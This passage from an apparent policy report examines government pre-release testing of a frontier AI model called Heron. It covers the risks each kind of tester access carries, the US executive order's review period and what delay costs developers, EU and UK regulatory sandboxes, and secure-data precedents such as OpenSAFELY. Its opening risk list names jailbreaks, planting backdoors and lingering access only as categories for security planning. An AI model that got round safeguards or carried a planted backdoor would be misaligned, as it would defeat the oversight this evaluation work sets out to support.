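- Capability reconstruction, or learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor.
- Jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards.
- Accidental exposure.
- Credential compromise, meaning stolen logins.
- Access persistence, when access continues after the test should have ended.

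The matrix also has a column for weaponisation, which the study treats as a possible outcome of the other risks. The study is less consistent about the number of access types. Its summary lists six, later chapters list seven, and the matrix has eight rows.

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without this kind of access. "Medium" means that the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. Some of the ratings are:

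| What the tester can do | Model theft | Ways around safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| See the training data | Not rated | Low | High | Not rated |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

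Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. They also stress that every kind carries some risk, even sending prompts. Letting testers send prompts to Heron adds little risk except before release, because any customer can do the same once it is on sale.

They list technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. Developers alone are responsible for all the technical controls, such as enclaves for the weights, hardware login keys and credentials that expire automatically. Evaluators are not solely responsible for any group of controls, but they share nearly all the procedural and contractual ones with developers, including staff vetting, security training and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data.

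Hurel and colleagues list no controls for model manipulation, which is surprising given how dangerous they consider write access. One control they list under jailbreaks, confining any further training to a sandbox, would help against manipulation too. None of the seven categories covers a developer that copies the tester's questions, so the matrix is more useful for protecting the company than the institute.

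### When the tester is a state

Hurel and colleagues considered only independent researchers and evaluation companies testing closed models. They explicitly excluded government regulators, so a developer can't simply apply the paper's controls to a test run by a state.

If the institute hosts Heron, it also has to do much of the technical work that the matrix assigns to developers. For example, the developer can't make a login expire on a machine it doesn't run. Contracts also protect the developer less. A developer can sue a testing firm that keeps a copy of its model, but Executive Order 14409 gives developers no new right to sue the US government.

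Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours. An intelligence agency that found Heron could break into a foreign government's computers might prefer not to tell the developer. Hurel and colleagues also name state-sponsored attackers as a main threat in every category except accidental exposure, so a company may trust its own government with a model but not a foreign government.

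A state has some advantages as a tester. It can vet its staff more thoroughly than a small firm can, put armed guards on the building, and prosecute people who leak secrets. It also doesn't sell AI consulting to the developer's rivals.

### How the US review shrank from 90 days to 30

President Trump was due to sign the executive order on AI on 21 May 2026. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft that would have given the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the period as at least 90 days. The difference matters to developers because 90 days is the maximum in Gizmodo's account but the minimum in SiliconANGLE's.

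Trump postponed the signing after several technology leaders objected. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, names Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks among them, and says OpenAI reportedly supported the order. Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump approved the order on 1 June, once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

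BGR found only one other notable change, which added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, called the order a minor win for the industry. The government still sets the standard for a covered model and helps choose who gets early access, and companies still worry that a voluntary scheme will become mandatory.

### What a month's wait costs

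Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days, and each one adds $10 million a month to its sales. A 30-day review delays those added sales by a month for each model, so the developer loses about $40 million a year across its four models. It can still release four models a year, because its engineers can work on the next one while officials test the previous one.

| Length of review | Share of the 90-day cycle | Sales lost in a year |
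|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | $19 million |
| 30 days | 33% | $40 million |
| 90 days | 100% | $120 million |

With a 90-day review, the company would finish each model just as the previous one went on sale, so its customers would always be a generation behind.

The loss shrinks if officials test Heron while the company does its own final checks. If those checks take 20 days, a 30-day review adds only 10 days. But officials reportedly want models that are nearly ready for launch, so less of the review can overlap with the company's checks. The loss grows if a rival releases an equally good model during the wait, or if testers find a serious fault on day 25 and the company needs two weeks to fix it.

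OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took longer than 30 days to go from government preview to public release, although its review came before the framework was ready. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been previewing the model with the government for a month when the limited launch began on 26 June. The public release followed 13 days later. Not all of that time was delay, since OpenAI was still testing the model's safeguards and some customers could already use it.

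Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the review could also delay access to new capabilities for businesses that build products on these models.

### Engineering, legal work and the choice of customers

To run Heron in a government facility, the company has to supply the software that spreads the model across many chips and get that software working on unfamiliar machines. If the company uses its own kind of chip, it may have to rewrite much of the software. Enclaves add more work, as Google found in the Gemini pilot, and slow the model down.

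The institute would also need a lot of hardware to repeat a large developer's tests. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 NVIDIA A100 GPU hours to search automatically for ways around the model's safeguards. To match that in 30 days, the institute would need about 120 servers with eight A100s each. It would do better to check a sample of that work and spend its own time on tests the company can't do.

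Testing also takes up developers' staff time. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington and kept them there to answer questions while the federal testing centre examined GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to decide who will deal with classified evaluations, get those people security clearances and write procedures for protecting confidential information.

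Restrictions on who may use a model create more legal work. After the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. When the government lifted its controls, it cleared Mythos 5 for US organisations first. Anthropic still had to coordinate with officials over access for other partners, including foreign ones, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

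GPT-5.6 initially went to about 20 companies. Axios reports that the government had approved each of them, whereas OpenAI says only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would have to approve every customer. It complained that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners in other countries. The complaint is reasonable, because companies worldwide use the same faulty software.

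### What a developer gains

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and with penetration testers, who try to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. They argue that similar audits would make customers, investors and insurers more confident about AI. Brundage and several of his co-authors work for organisations that audit or test AI, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

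One proposal for auditing AI companies has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. A good result for Heron would therefore be useful evidence, but it wouldn't prove that the company had hidden nothing. It could also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changed the model.

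A government test result may be more believable than one from a firm the developer pays. But customers have to be able to read it, and a hospital choosing an AI model can't learn much from a classified report.

Secret questions can also protect a developer from accusations of cheating. Bucknall and colleagues recall that GPT-4 impressed people by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing with code. The drawing is less impressive if GPT-4 had seen similar ones in training, and the internet has many TikZ animals. If the institute writes new questions and keeps them on its own machines, the company can show that Heron had no chance to memorise them.

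Officials may also know things the company can't easily learn, such as which hacking methods a hostile state is using. After GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" following its exchange with the administration. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that he also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". Altman has good reason to flatter officials who may influence his next launch, so the changes are better evidence than his praise that the exchange was useful.

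An early warning of a serious fault can be worth the delay a review causes. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, customers who had started using the model lost it without warning, which is worse for them than a late launch. But extensive testing before the launch hadn't prevented the withdrawal, so a developer can't count on a review to find every serious fault.

Legal certainty is the weakest benefit in the United States. Axios reports that companies wanted to know early whether models in development would fall under the framework. When Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". A developer that completes the review therefore has no approval to rely on if officials change their minds. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy" that creates major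 uncertainty. A regulatory sandbox can offer firmer protection, including relief from some fines.

Levi and colleagues expect that a company that does not take part could also be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner.

### Large laboratories, start-ups and open-weight developers

Much of the cost of a test is the same whatever the company's size. If the legal, security and engineering work costs $2 million, that is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 10% for a start-up with sales of $20 million. If the start-up also spends $2 million a month on salaries and computing, a 30-day wait doubles the cost.

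| | Large laboratory | Start-up | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Many, including the weights | Perhaps one method that the whole business depends on | Training data and methods, since it will publish the weights |
| Delay | Loses part of its lead over rivals | May run short of money | Also holds up people who want to adapt the model |
| Engineering and legal work | Can assign existing staff | May have to hire specialists | Has to make the model run on other people's machines anyway |
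| Main benefit | Fewer surprises after launch | A reputation it doesn't yet have | A last chance to find a danger before publication |

An open-weight developer loses little commercially if someone steals its weights a month before their planned release, though the theft could be dangerous if the test would have stopped publication. Open-weight developers also have the most to gain from an early warning, but the US framework reportedly leaves out open models.

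### Do these schemes favour large companies?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks Trump to publish the US framework, arguing that sharing it only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench their models. The letter accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts for security, but not the framework's standards, requirements and structure. If only large developers know the rules, they can prepare months ahead while smaller ones have to guess.

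Early access could also give some companies an advantage. If a start-up's competitor is among the first 20 companies to get a new model, that competitor has a head start on building products with it. The Center for American Progress raises the more serious possibility that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested. This is hypothetical, but outsiders would find it hard to detect if the process were secret.

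Just Security notes that companies often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest. A large lab might well accept a month's delay if the same rules make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

A test that applies only to the most capable models mainly slows down the leading developers. A start-up with a less capable model can release it at once, which gives it time to catch up. The danger of entrenching the leaders seems to come less from testing than from secret rules, the choice of early customers and thresholds that are too low.

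Shared public facilities could give small companies things they can't afford, such as a guarded computer room, biologists with security clearances and a well-tested set of questions. A start-up could then get a result as credible as a large laboratory's. More than 20 founders and executives, mostly from small companies, argued in a letter publicised by Americans for Responsible Innovation that two public initiatives help start-ups through research, partnerships and standards. These were the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of today's federal testing centre, and NAIRR, a programme that gives researchers computing power. The letter is some evidence that small companies want public support, but it does not show that a secure test facility would save them money.

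A public facility would also need enough capacity. If four large developers each released four models a year, they would need 16 tests. An institute that could manage only 12 would probably test the most powerful models first, and start-ups would wait longest. It could reserve some places for small companies and charge large ones more.

### What developers have said and done

OpenAI has accepted government testing while objecting to how it works. It agreed to the limited launch of GPT-5.6 because it saw this as the "strongest path to broader availability", but Altman announced it publicly as "bad news". Anthropic goes further in principle by supporting a legal power to block unsafe models.

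Some of the people who opposed the 90-day draft run companies that cooperate with testers. Musk's xAI has a testing agreement with the federal centre, and Meta attended the August White House meeting where the companies agreed to the proposed arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

These companies seem willing to let the government test their models but don't want it to control when the models launch or who their customers are. Their cooperation since June is hard to interpret, though, because the others had all seen what happened to Anthropic.

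NVIDIA argues in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than on one frontier model. The company sells chips to people who run open models, so it has a commercial reason to want more of those models. But its argument also implies that if a review discourages a developer from publishing a model, the businesses and researchers who would have adapted it lose out too.

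## Regulatory sandboxes in finance and under the EU AI Act

Many of American developers' complaints are about uncertainty over the rules. Financial start-ups had a similar complaint ten years ago, and regulators responded with supervised trials in regulatory sandboxes. The EU has since included sandboxes in its AI Act. These programmes have detailed procedures for admitting a product, stopping a trial and reporting the results, all of which a regulator would need to test Heron.

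### The FCA's sandbox from application to exit

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. British law forbids most financial business without the FCA's authorisation, which takes time and money to get. A start-up often needed customers to show that its product worked, but couldn't legally serve them without authorisation.

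To enter the sandbox, a firm has to show that its product is meant for the UK market, is genuinely new and could benefit consumers. It also has to show that it needs a sandbox test and is ready for one. The FCA received 146 applications in the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms went on to test, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Since 2021 firms have been able to apply at any time.

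The firm and an FCA case officer then design the test. They agree how many customers can take part, what the firm will measure and how it will compensate customers if something goes wrong. Tests usually last up to six months. There is no standard limit on customers, because a faulty budgeting app does less damage than a faulty pension product. A new firm gets a restricted authorisation that covers only the test. The FCA can also explain how its rules apply, waive some of them, or promise not to take enforcement action as long as the firm keeps to the agreed terms, but it can't waive laws made by Parliament.

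Other safeguards depended on the product. Firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad had to guarantee the money and refund customers in full if it went missing. Firms offering automated financial advice had qualified advisers check what the software recommended. Every firm also needed a plan for closing its test early with as little harm to customers as possible.

At the end of the test, the firm sends the FCA a final report. If it wants to offer the product widely, it asks the FCA to lift the restrictions on its authorisation. About 90% of the firms that completed a test in the first round went on towards a wider launch, but the FCA had picked these firms partly because they were ready, and the figure leaves out firms that never finished.

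### Capital, survival and selection

The main study of the sandbox's effects is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues. They found that entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by 15% and its probability of raising any capital by 50%. The 50% is a relative increase, so a firm with a 10% chance of raising money would have a 15% chance after entering. Entry also improved firms' survival rates and led to more patents.

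Comparing sandbox firms with other start-ups would exaggerate these effects, because the FCA chooses promising firms that investors might have backed anyway. Firms entered the sandbox in rounds, so Cornelli and colleagues compared earlier entrants with firms that had not yet entered. These later entrants also passed the FCA's selection, so their funding before entry gives some idea of what the earlier ones would have raised without the sandbox.

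This removes much of the selection problem, though probably not all of it. Firms decide when to apply, and some may apply just as their product starts to attract investors. Some of the investment attributed to the sandbox would then have come without it.

The effect was stronger for smaller and younger firms. That fits the explanation that investors know little about such firms and treat the FCA's scrutiny as useful information. A leading AI developer easily attracts investors' attention, so it would gain much less from this effect.

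Funding is also a poor measure of safety. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports that supporters cite the British funding results as evidence that sandboxes work. Critics reply that a sandbox can give firms a façade of legitimacy while doing little about risks to the wider system. The funding results are compatible with both views, since investors may fund a firm because its product has improved or because they see admission to the sandbox as the regulator's endorsement. To settle this, researchers would have to compare harm to customers, such as losses and complaints, at firms inside and outside the sandbox.

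### Data and computing power from the regulator

Some firms need data more than legal permission. A start-up building fraud-detection software needs bank transactions to develop it on, but banks can't simply hand over their customers' records. In 2020 the FCA and the City of London Corporation, the local authority for London's financial district, began piloting the Digital Sandbox. This online platform offers *synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Twenty-eight teams took part in the pilot, and the FCA made the platform permanent in 2023.

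In 2025, the FCA and NVIDIA launched the Supercharged Sandbox, which lets financial firms experiment with AI on NVIDIA's hardware and software. The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, launched the same year, helps firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among its first participants.

It is harder to say what these schemes have achieved. The FCA's evaluation of the Digital Sandbox pilot relied largely on participants' reports of their own progress, and it had no comparison group like the one in the study of funding. Participants who have just received free data and support are likely to be positive about it.

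The Digital Sandbox is closer to a secure test environment than the original programme. The authority provides the platform and the test material, and the firm brings its software, much as the institute would provide machines and questions for Heron. But a leak would do far less harm, because the records are artificial and firms mostly bring early prototypes rather than finished products worth stealing.

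### The sandbox plan, suspension and the exit report

The AI Act extends supervised trials to a much wider range of products. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires every EU country to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, although several countries can share one. Companies join voluntarily before they put an AI system on the market, whereas the Commission can use Article 92 without a developer's consent.

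The Act's strictest rules for products apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, a company needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. *From Blueprint to Reality*, a policy brief from the Brussels AI institute FARI, calls high-risk systems the most logical candidates for a sandbox because most of the Act's obligations apply to them.

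Each trial begins with a sandbox plan that the company and the authority agree on. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, lists the plan's minimum contents. The plan would give an end date, the trial's goals and the legal requirements it will examine. It would also state whether the system processes personal data and, where the risks justify it, how the company will handle serious incidents. The list doesn't include where the system will run, who may copy it or what happens to copies afterwards.

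During the trial, officials advise the company on risks and on how to comply. They can also supervise tests in real-world conditions. The draft would let them request more information from the company and would require them to keep secure records of the trial.

If officials find a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must reduce it. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the trial, temporarily or permanently, and must then inform the AI Office. The draft would also allow a suspension if the company broke the terms of the plan or asked for one.

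Looking for a fix before stopping the test makes sense when a hiring tool turns out to be biased, because its engineers can correct it while the trial continues. But if an agent has started to attack outside companies, the authority should stop the test at once and look for a fix afterwards.

When a trial ends, the company can ask for written proof of what it completed. The authority also writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The draft would require this report within two months. Bodies that later assess the product must take both documents into account favourably and speed up their work "to a reasonable extent". The documents do not amount to approval, so even after months of supervision, the company would still need a full conformity assessment before selling the system.

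The Commission can see the exit report only if the company agrees, and the authority can publish it only if the company explicitly consents. Companies would be reluctant to reveal problems without some confidentiality. But requiring the company's consent would be a serious mistake for a test like Heron's, because the company could withhold an alarming result from the Commission.

### Fines and liability

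Authorities can't fine a company for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped to supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. A company that tests medical software without involving the data protection authority could therefore still be fined for misusing patients' records.

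The company also remains liable for any damage the trial causes to third parties. Suppose a company is testing hiring software that wrongly rejects applicants because of a fault nobody noticed. If the company followed the plan and the guidance, it won't get a fine under the AI Act, but the applicants can still sue it under ordinary liability law.

This is less generous than the British model, because the FCA can waive some of its own rules, while companies in an AI Act sandbox are only spared a penalty for breaking the rules that apply to them. European data protection sandboxes offer even less flexibility. France's data protection authority calls its programme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox", because taking part doesn't free anyone from legal constraints.

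### Article 59 and the isolated environment

The Act's sandbox rules require something like a secure test environment only for personal data. A hospital that collected scans to treat patients can't normally let a software company reuse them to develop a product. Article 59 allows such reuse in a sandbox under certain conditions. Recital 140 adds that companies' other duties under data protection law, and the rights of the people whose data is used, still apply.

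The European Commission's *Article 59* lists ten conditions, and a project must meet all of them. The system must serve a substantial public interest in an area such as health, the environment, energy, transport or public services. The company can use the data only if it needs it to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. The project must also have monitoring that can detect high risks to the people whose data is used, and a way to stop the processing if necessary.

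The data must also be kept in a "functionally separate, isolated and protected data processing environment" that only authorised people can access. Companies can share the original data only as data protection law allows, and they can't share any personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside it. They must delete the personal data when the trial ends or the retention period runs out.

These conditions cover isolation, egress control and destruction, which are also parts of Heron's test. But Article 59 puts the environment "under the control of the prospective provider", the company developing the system, so that company chooses and runs the machines. "Functionally separate" probably allows a walled-off part of the company's usual cloud account, since the phrase doesn't mention separate hardware or a separate building. The authority supervises the trial, but Article 59 doesn't give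 it a key to the environment, and doesn't require attestation of the software or independent proof that the company deleted the data.

Leaving patients' records with the company, rather than sending them to a government computer, avoids creating another copy for thieves to steal. Many authorities also have no suitable computers, and the company is legally responsible for the data and can expect claims if it leaks. The arrangement works reasonably well against outside thieves and careless employees, but it relies on the company's honesty. A regulator testing Heron can't rely on that, because the company would have reasons to cheat.

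The ban on sharing also covers only personal data, so the company can take the finished system out of the sandbox and sell it, which is the purpose of the trial. But models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If somebody could extract a patient's details from the model, its weights arguably contain personal data, and the company might have to retrain the model before selling it. Article 59 doesn't settle this question. Checking the model's outputs for memorised records would help, but the article doesn't require it.

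Companies must keep logs of the data processing for as long as they take part in the sandbox, unless another law sets a different period. An investigator who suspects a leak a year after the trial might therefore find no logs. The company must also keep a detailed description of the training and testing and the results, but that wouldn't show who opened a particular file.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

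EU countries originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. As of August 2025, only Spain had a working one, five countries were setting one up, and 16 had not announced any plans, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin cites in *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

The EU then gave them another year as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the political agreement to 7 May 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in late June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The main dates now appear in EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October:

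| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's rules apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Every country needs a working AI sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates |

The new schedule is more sensible than the old one, which had sandboxes opening on the day many of the high-risk rules took effect. Companies now get four months between the two dates, but authorities can take up to three months to decide on an application. A company that applies to a sandbox opening on the last permitted day might get its answer in early November, leaving one month in which it must still negotiate the plan. A country that waits until the deadline to open its sandbox will therefore offer advice too late for hiring software and similar products.

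Article 58 leaves the details of how sandboxes work to the Commission, which published its draft on 2 December 2025. The Commission adopted the final regulation on 10 November 2026, according to *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. Countries therefore have less than nine months to build sandboxes that follow the regulation.

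According to the final regulation's recitals, which explain its aims, small companies should normally take part for free, and authorities can charge larger ones what the service costs. Rejected applicants can appeal. All authorities should use common templates and depart from them only where strictly necessary.

The recitals also encourage authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer companies to it. They mention the EU's AI Factories, which give companies access to supercomputers, and its Testing and Experimentation Facilities. On this basis, a country could connect its sandbox to properly isolated machines. But the recitals don't require this, and a country can meet its obligation with a team of lawyers and engineers who have no computers for testing.

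The amendments also allow the AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox. It would mainly serve products whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside them, such as a chatbot that Heron's company built on Heron. Under the original proposal, this sandbox would have started in 2028, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The adopted text sets no date and states only that the AI Office "may" open one. Small and medium-sized companies would have priority, so a leading developer could have to wait behind them.

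### The data protection supervisor's comments

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, commented on the draft regulation on 6 March 2026. Its most important point was that a company still needs a valid legal basis for using personal data when it tests a system outside Article 59, which covers only certain systems in the public interest. The EDPS asked the Commission to state this explicitly in a recital.

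The EDPS also wanted each sandbox plan to specify which categories of personal data the company may process and with what safeguards, whereas the draft asked only whether the system used personal data. A plan that names the categories is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can compare it with the data on the machines.

The draft required authorities to consider whether a project was economically viable when choosing participants. The EDPS thought this might be complex or even impossible for them to judge, and recommended clear criteria if the Commission kept the test. It also asked for clearer rules on cooperation with the authorities that protect fundamental rights, and for confirmation that the AI Office must be informed of temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones.

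The Commission corrected a mistaken reference to the European Data Protection Board, as the EDPS had asked, but the final recitals do not include the statement about needing a legal basis. Data protection law requires one anyway, so the omission makes no difference to companies with good legal advice. It is more likely to cause problems for a start-up that assumes admission to a sandbox gives it permission to use the data.

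### Spain's sandbox and the Council's principles

Spain opened its sandbox in 2025, well before the deadline, with 12 high-risk AI systems. In December of that year, the Spanish AI authority, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the Act based on this experience. Companies that never entered the sandbox can use the guidelines too, which helps while the official technical standards are late.

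Guidelines are evidence that the officials learned something, but they don't show whether the 12 systems became safer, reached the market sooner or passed their assessments more easily than they would have without the sandbox. Twelve systems are also too few for a statistical study like the British one.

Other countries may not copy Spain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, some are putting a dedicated AI agency in charge of sandboxes, while others are relying on existing regulators. Existing regulators know their industries, but a central agency can more easily afford AI specialists. In its study of finance, cited by Marcelin, the World Bank warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh a sandbox's benefits.

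The EU also wants to extend sandboxes beyond AI. CIPL (2025), an industry-backed think tank, sees opportunities for them in online safety and cybersecurity. On 4 December 2026 the Council announced common principles for sandboxes in every field. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that national rules should cover participants' liability, intellectual property, confidential information and what happens after the trial. Countries should also have procedures for ending experiments that fail or could cause harm.

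The principles are a recommendation, so countries can ignore them. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) nevertheless regards the Commission's September proposal for them as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The proposal may have that effect if authorities use what they learn in trials to remove rules that don't work. The reference to intellectual property is useful for confidential models but vague, because it leaves each country to decide how to protect a company's secrets.

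### Capture, favouritism and too little reward

Officials who spend months helping a company may start to treat its success as their own. The Act adds to this risk of regulatory capture by requiring them to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". FARI's brief discusses which authority should run a sandbox. One candidate is the authority that polices products already on sale, whose officials understand the risks best but might later have to act against a product they helped design. Supporters of sandboxes reply that regulators who see a product early write better rules, and that authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them. Giving advice and enforcement to different teams would keep most of the benefit of seeing products early and reduce the conflict of interest.

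A related worry is that sandboxes favour the companies they admit, which get free or cheap advice and may look better to investors, while their competitors pay lawyers to answer the same questions. The final regulation's common criteria and right of appeal make an unfair choice easier to challenge. Free entry helps small companies, although sceptics cited by The Regulatory Review doubt that these companies have the legal expertise to get through the process. Publishing the exit reports would spread the benefits most widely, but it requires the company's consent.

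Other critics fear weaker protection for the public. A real-world test may harm people if it goes wrong, and Marcelin warns that companies might choose the least strict country. Supporters usually reply that the law still applies in a sandbox and victims can still claim damages. Common templates should also make national sandboxes more alike. But the Commission wants countries to recognise each other's results. A favourable report from one country would then help a company in all the others, which makes a lenient sandbox more attractive. The AI Office should therefore compare how often each authority finds problems, and look closely at any that almost never does.

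Companies may gain too little from joining a sandbox. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists attractiveness to companies as one of three main challenges, along with capacity and coordination. A company has to show its unfinished product to officials, remains liable for damage and leaves without an approval. Some critics think the liability alone could deter developers.

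Removing liability would be a poor solution, because injured people would bear the losses from the company's experiment. Treating a favourable exit report as proof of compliance would be a stronger incentive, but it would increase the selected companies' advantage and the pressure on officials to write favourable reports. The Act's compromise of faster assessment without automatic approval seems about right for start-ups that need advice, but it offers little to a large developer that already employs specialists in the Act.

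### A procedure without custody

Suppose the company that makes the chatbot Heron enters it in a future sandbox run by the AI Office. Heron's weights can stay on the company's servers throughout the trial. If the office suspends the trial, it will need other legal powers to keep the model off the market.

The FCA doesn't need custody of the product because financial harm usually grows with the number of customers, and firms can often compensate them for it. If a test is limited to 500 customers with £200 each at stake, their direct losses can't exceed £100,000, and the firm can set that amount aside beforehand. Limiting the number of users in a test doesn't cap the harm from an AI model in the same way, because any number of people could use a single stolen copy.

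Regulatory sandboxes are therefore a better precedent for the procedure of a model test than for containing the model. A regulator could adopt the written plan, the end date, the reporting deadline and the right of appeal almost unchanged. But it would have to let officials stop a dangerous test before looking for a fix, and it would have to send the report to the responsible authorities whether or not the company agrees. The plan would also need a section on custody that covers the machines, the keys, the files that may leave and the proof of deletion. Article 59 is a starting point for that section if the company and the regulator share control of the isolated environment.

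## Precedents for inspecting secrets in closed facilities

Regulatory sandboxes offer little guidance on custody, but other regimes have dealt with it for decades. Researchers analyse confidential health and tax records that they can't take away. British engineers examined Huawei's source code in a building that Huawei owned. Arms control experts have built instruments to check a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. In each case, outsiders need to learn about something its holder won't release, much as the institute does with Heron.

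### The Five Safes

Statistical offices collect tax, business and census records on a promise of secrecy, but researchers could learn a lot from them. In the 2000s, the UK's Office for National Statistics ran a Virtual Microdata Laboratory, where approved researchers analysed such records on the office's own computers and took away only results that staff had checked. The framework that describes this arrangement, the *Five Safes*, is now common in research centres. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) presents it as five kinds of risk:

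- Safe people: do the researchers have the right training, and do they know their duties?
- Safe projects: is the research lawful and a good use of the data?
- Safe data: how easily could somebody identify a person in the records?
- Safe settings: what technical controls limit access?
- Safe outputs: could the published results reveal anything about a person?

Ritchie, who helped develop the framework at the statistics office, treats these as separate controls that work together. An office that publishes a file for anyone to download has to remove nearly all the detail, but a guarded centre can keep more. The institute can't make Heron's weights, the "data" in this case, safer by removing the dangerous parts, because that would produce a different model. So it has to rely more on the other four controls.

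### OpenSAFELY's researchers never see the records

In most research centres of this kind, researchers can view individual records, usually through a remote desktop. OpenSAFELY, which an Oxford-led team built during the Covid-19 pandemic, doesn't let researchers view individual records. It covers the family doctors' records of more than 99% of England's population.

*OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps patient records in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, the two companies that already store them for doctors. A researcher writes a program on an ordinary computer and tests it on dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but describes no real people. The program then runs inside the data centre, where it selects the patients and calculates the results. The researcher can view the resulting tables and graphs on a remote desktop, but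 needs approval to take them out.

A public website logs the queries that researchers run on the real records, so anyone who searched for a particular person would leave a trace. The institute couldn't publish such a log, because its test code may reveal its secret questions. It could instead keep a sealed log and open it if a dispute arose.

### Two harmless tables

Even a table of totals can give somebody away. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* gives an example with two tables on heart disease, one for everybody and one for men. These are the rows for people aged 21 to 30, with the subtraction added:

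| | People | With heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 20 | 8 |
| Men | 19 | 7 |
| Women, by subtraction | 1 | 1 |

Together, the two published rows show that the group contains one woman and that she has heart disease, although neither row describes a single person. Anyone who knows who she is therefore learns her diagnosis. Statisticians call this *differencing*.

OpenSAFELY's researchers must remove every count of 7 or fewer, then round the rest to the nearest 5. The row for everybody becomes 20 people with 10 cases, and the row for men becomes 20 people with the number of cases removed. Subtracting the men's row from the total now gives zero women and no longer reveals a diagnosis.

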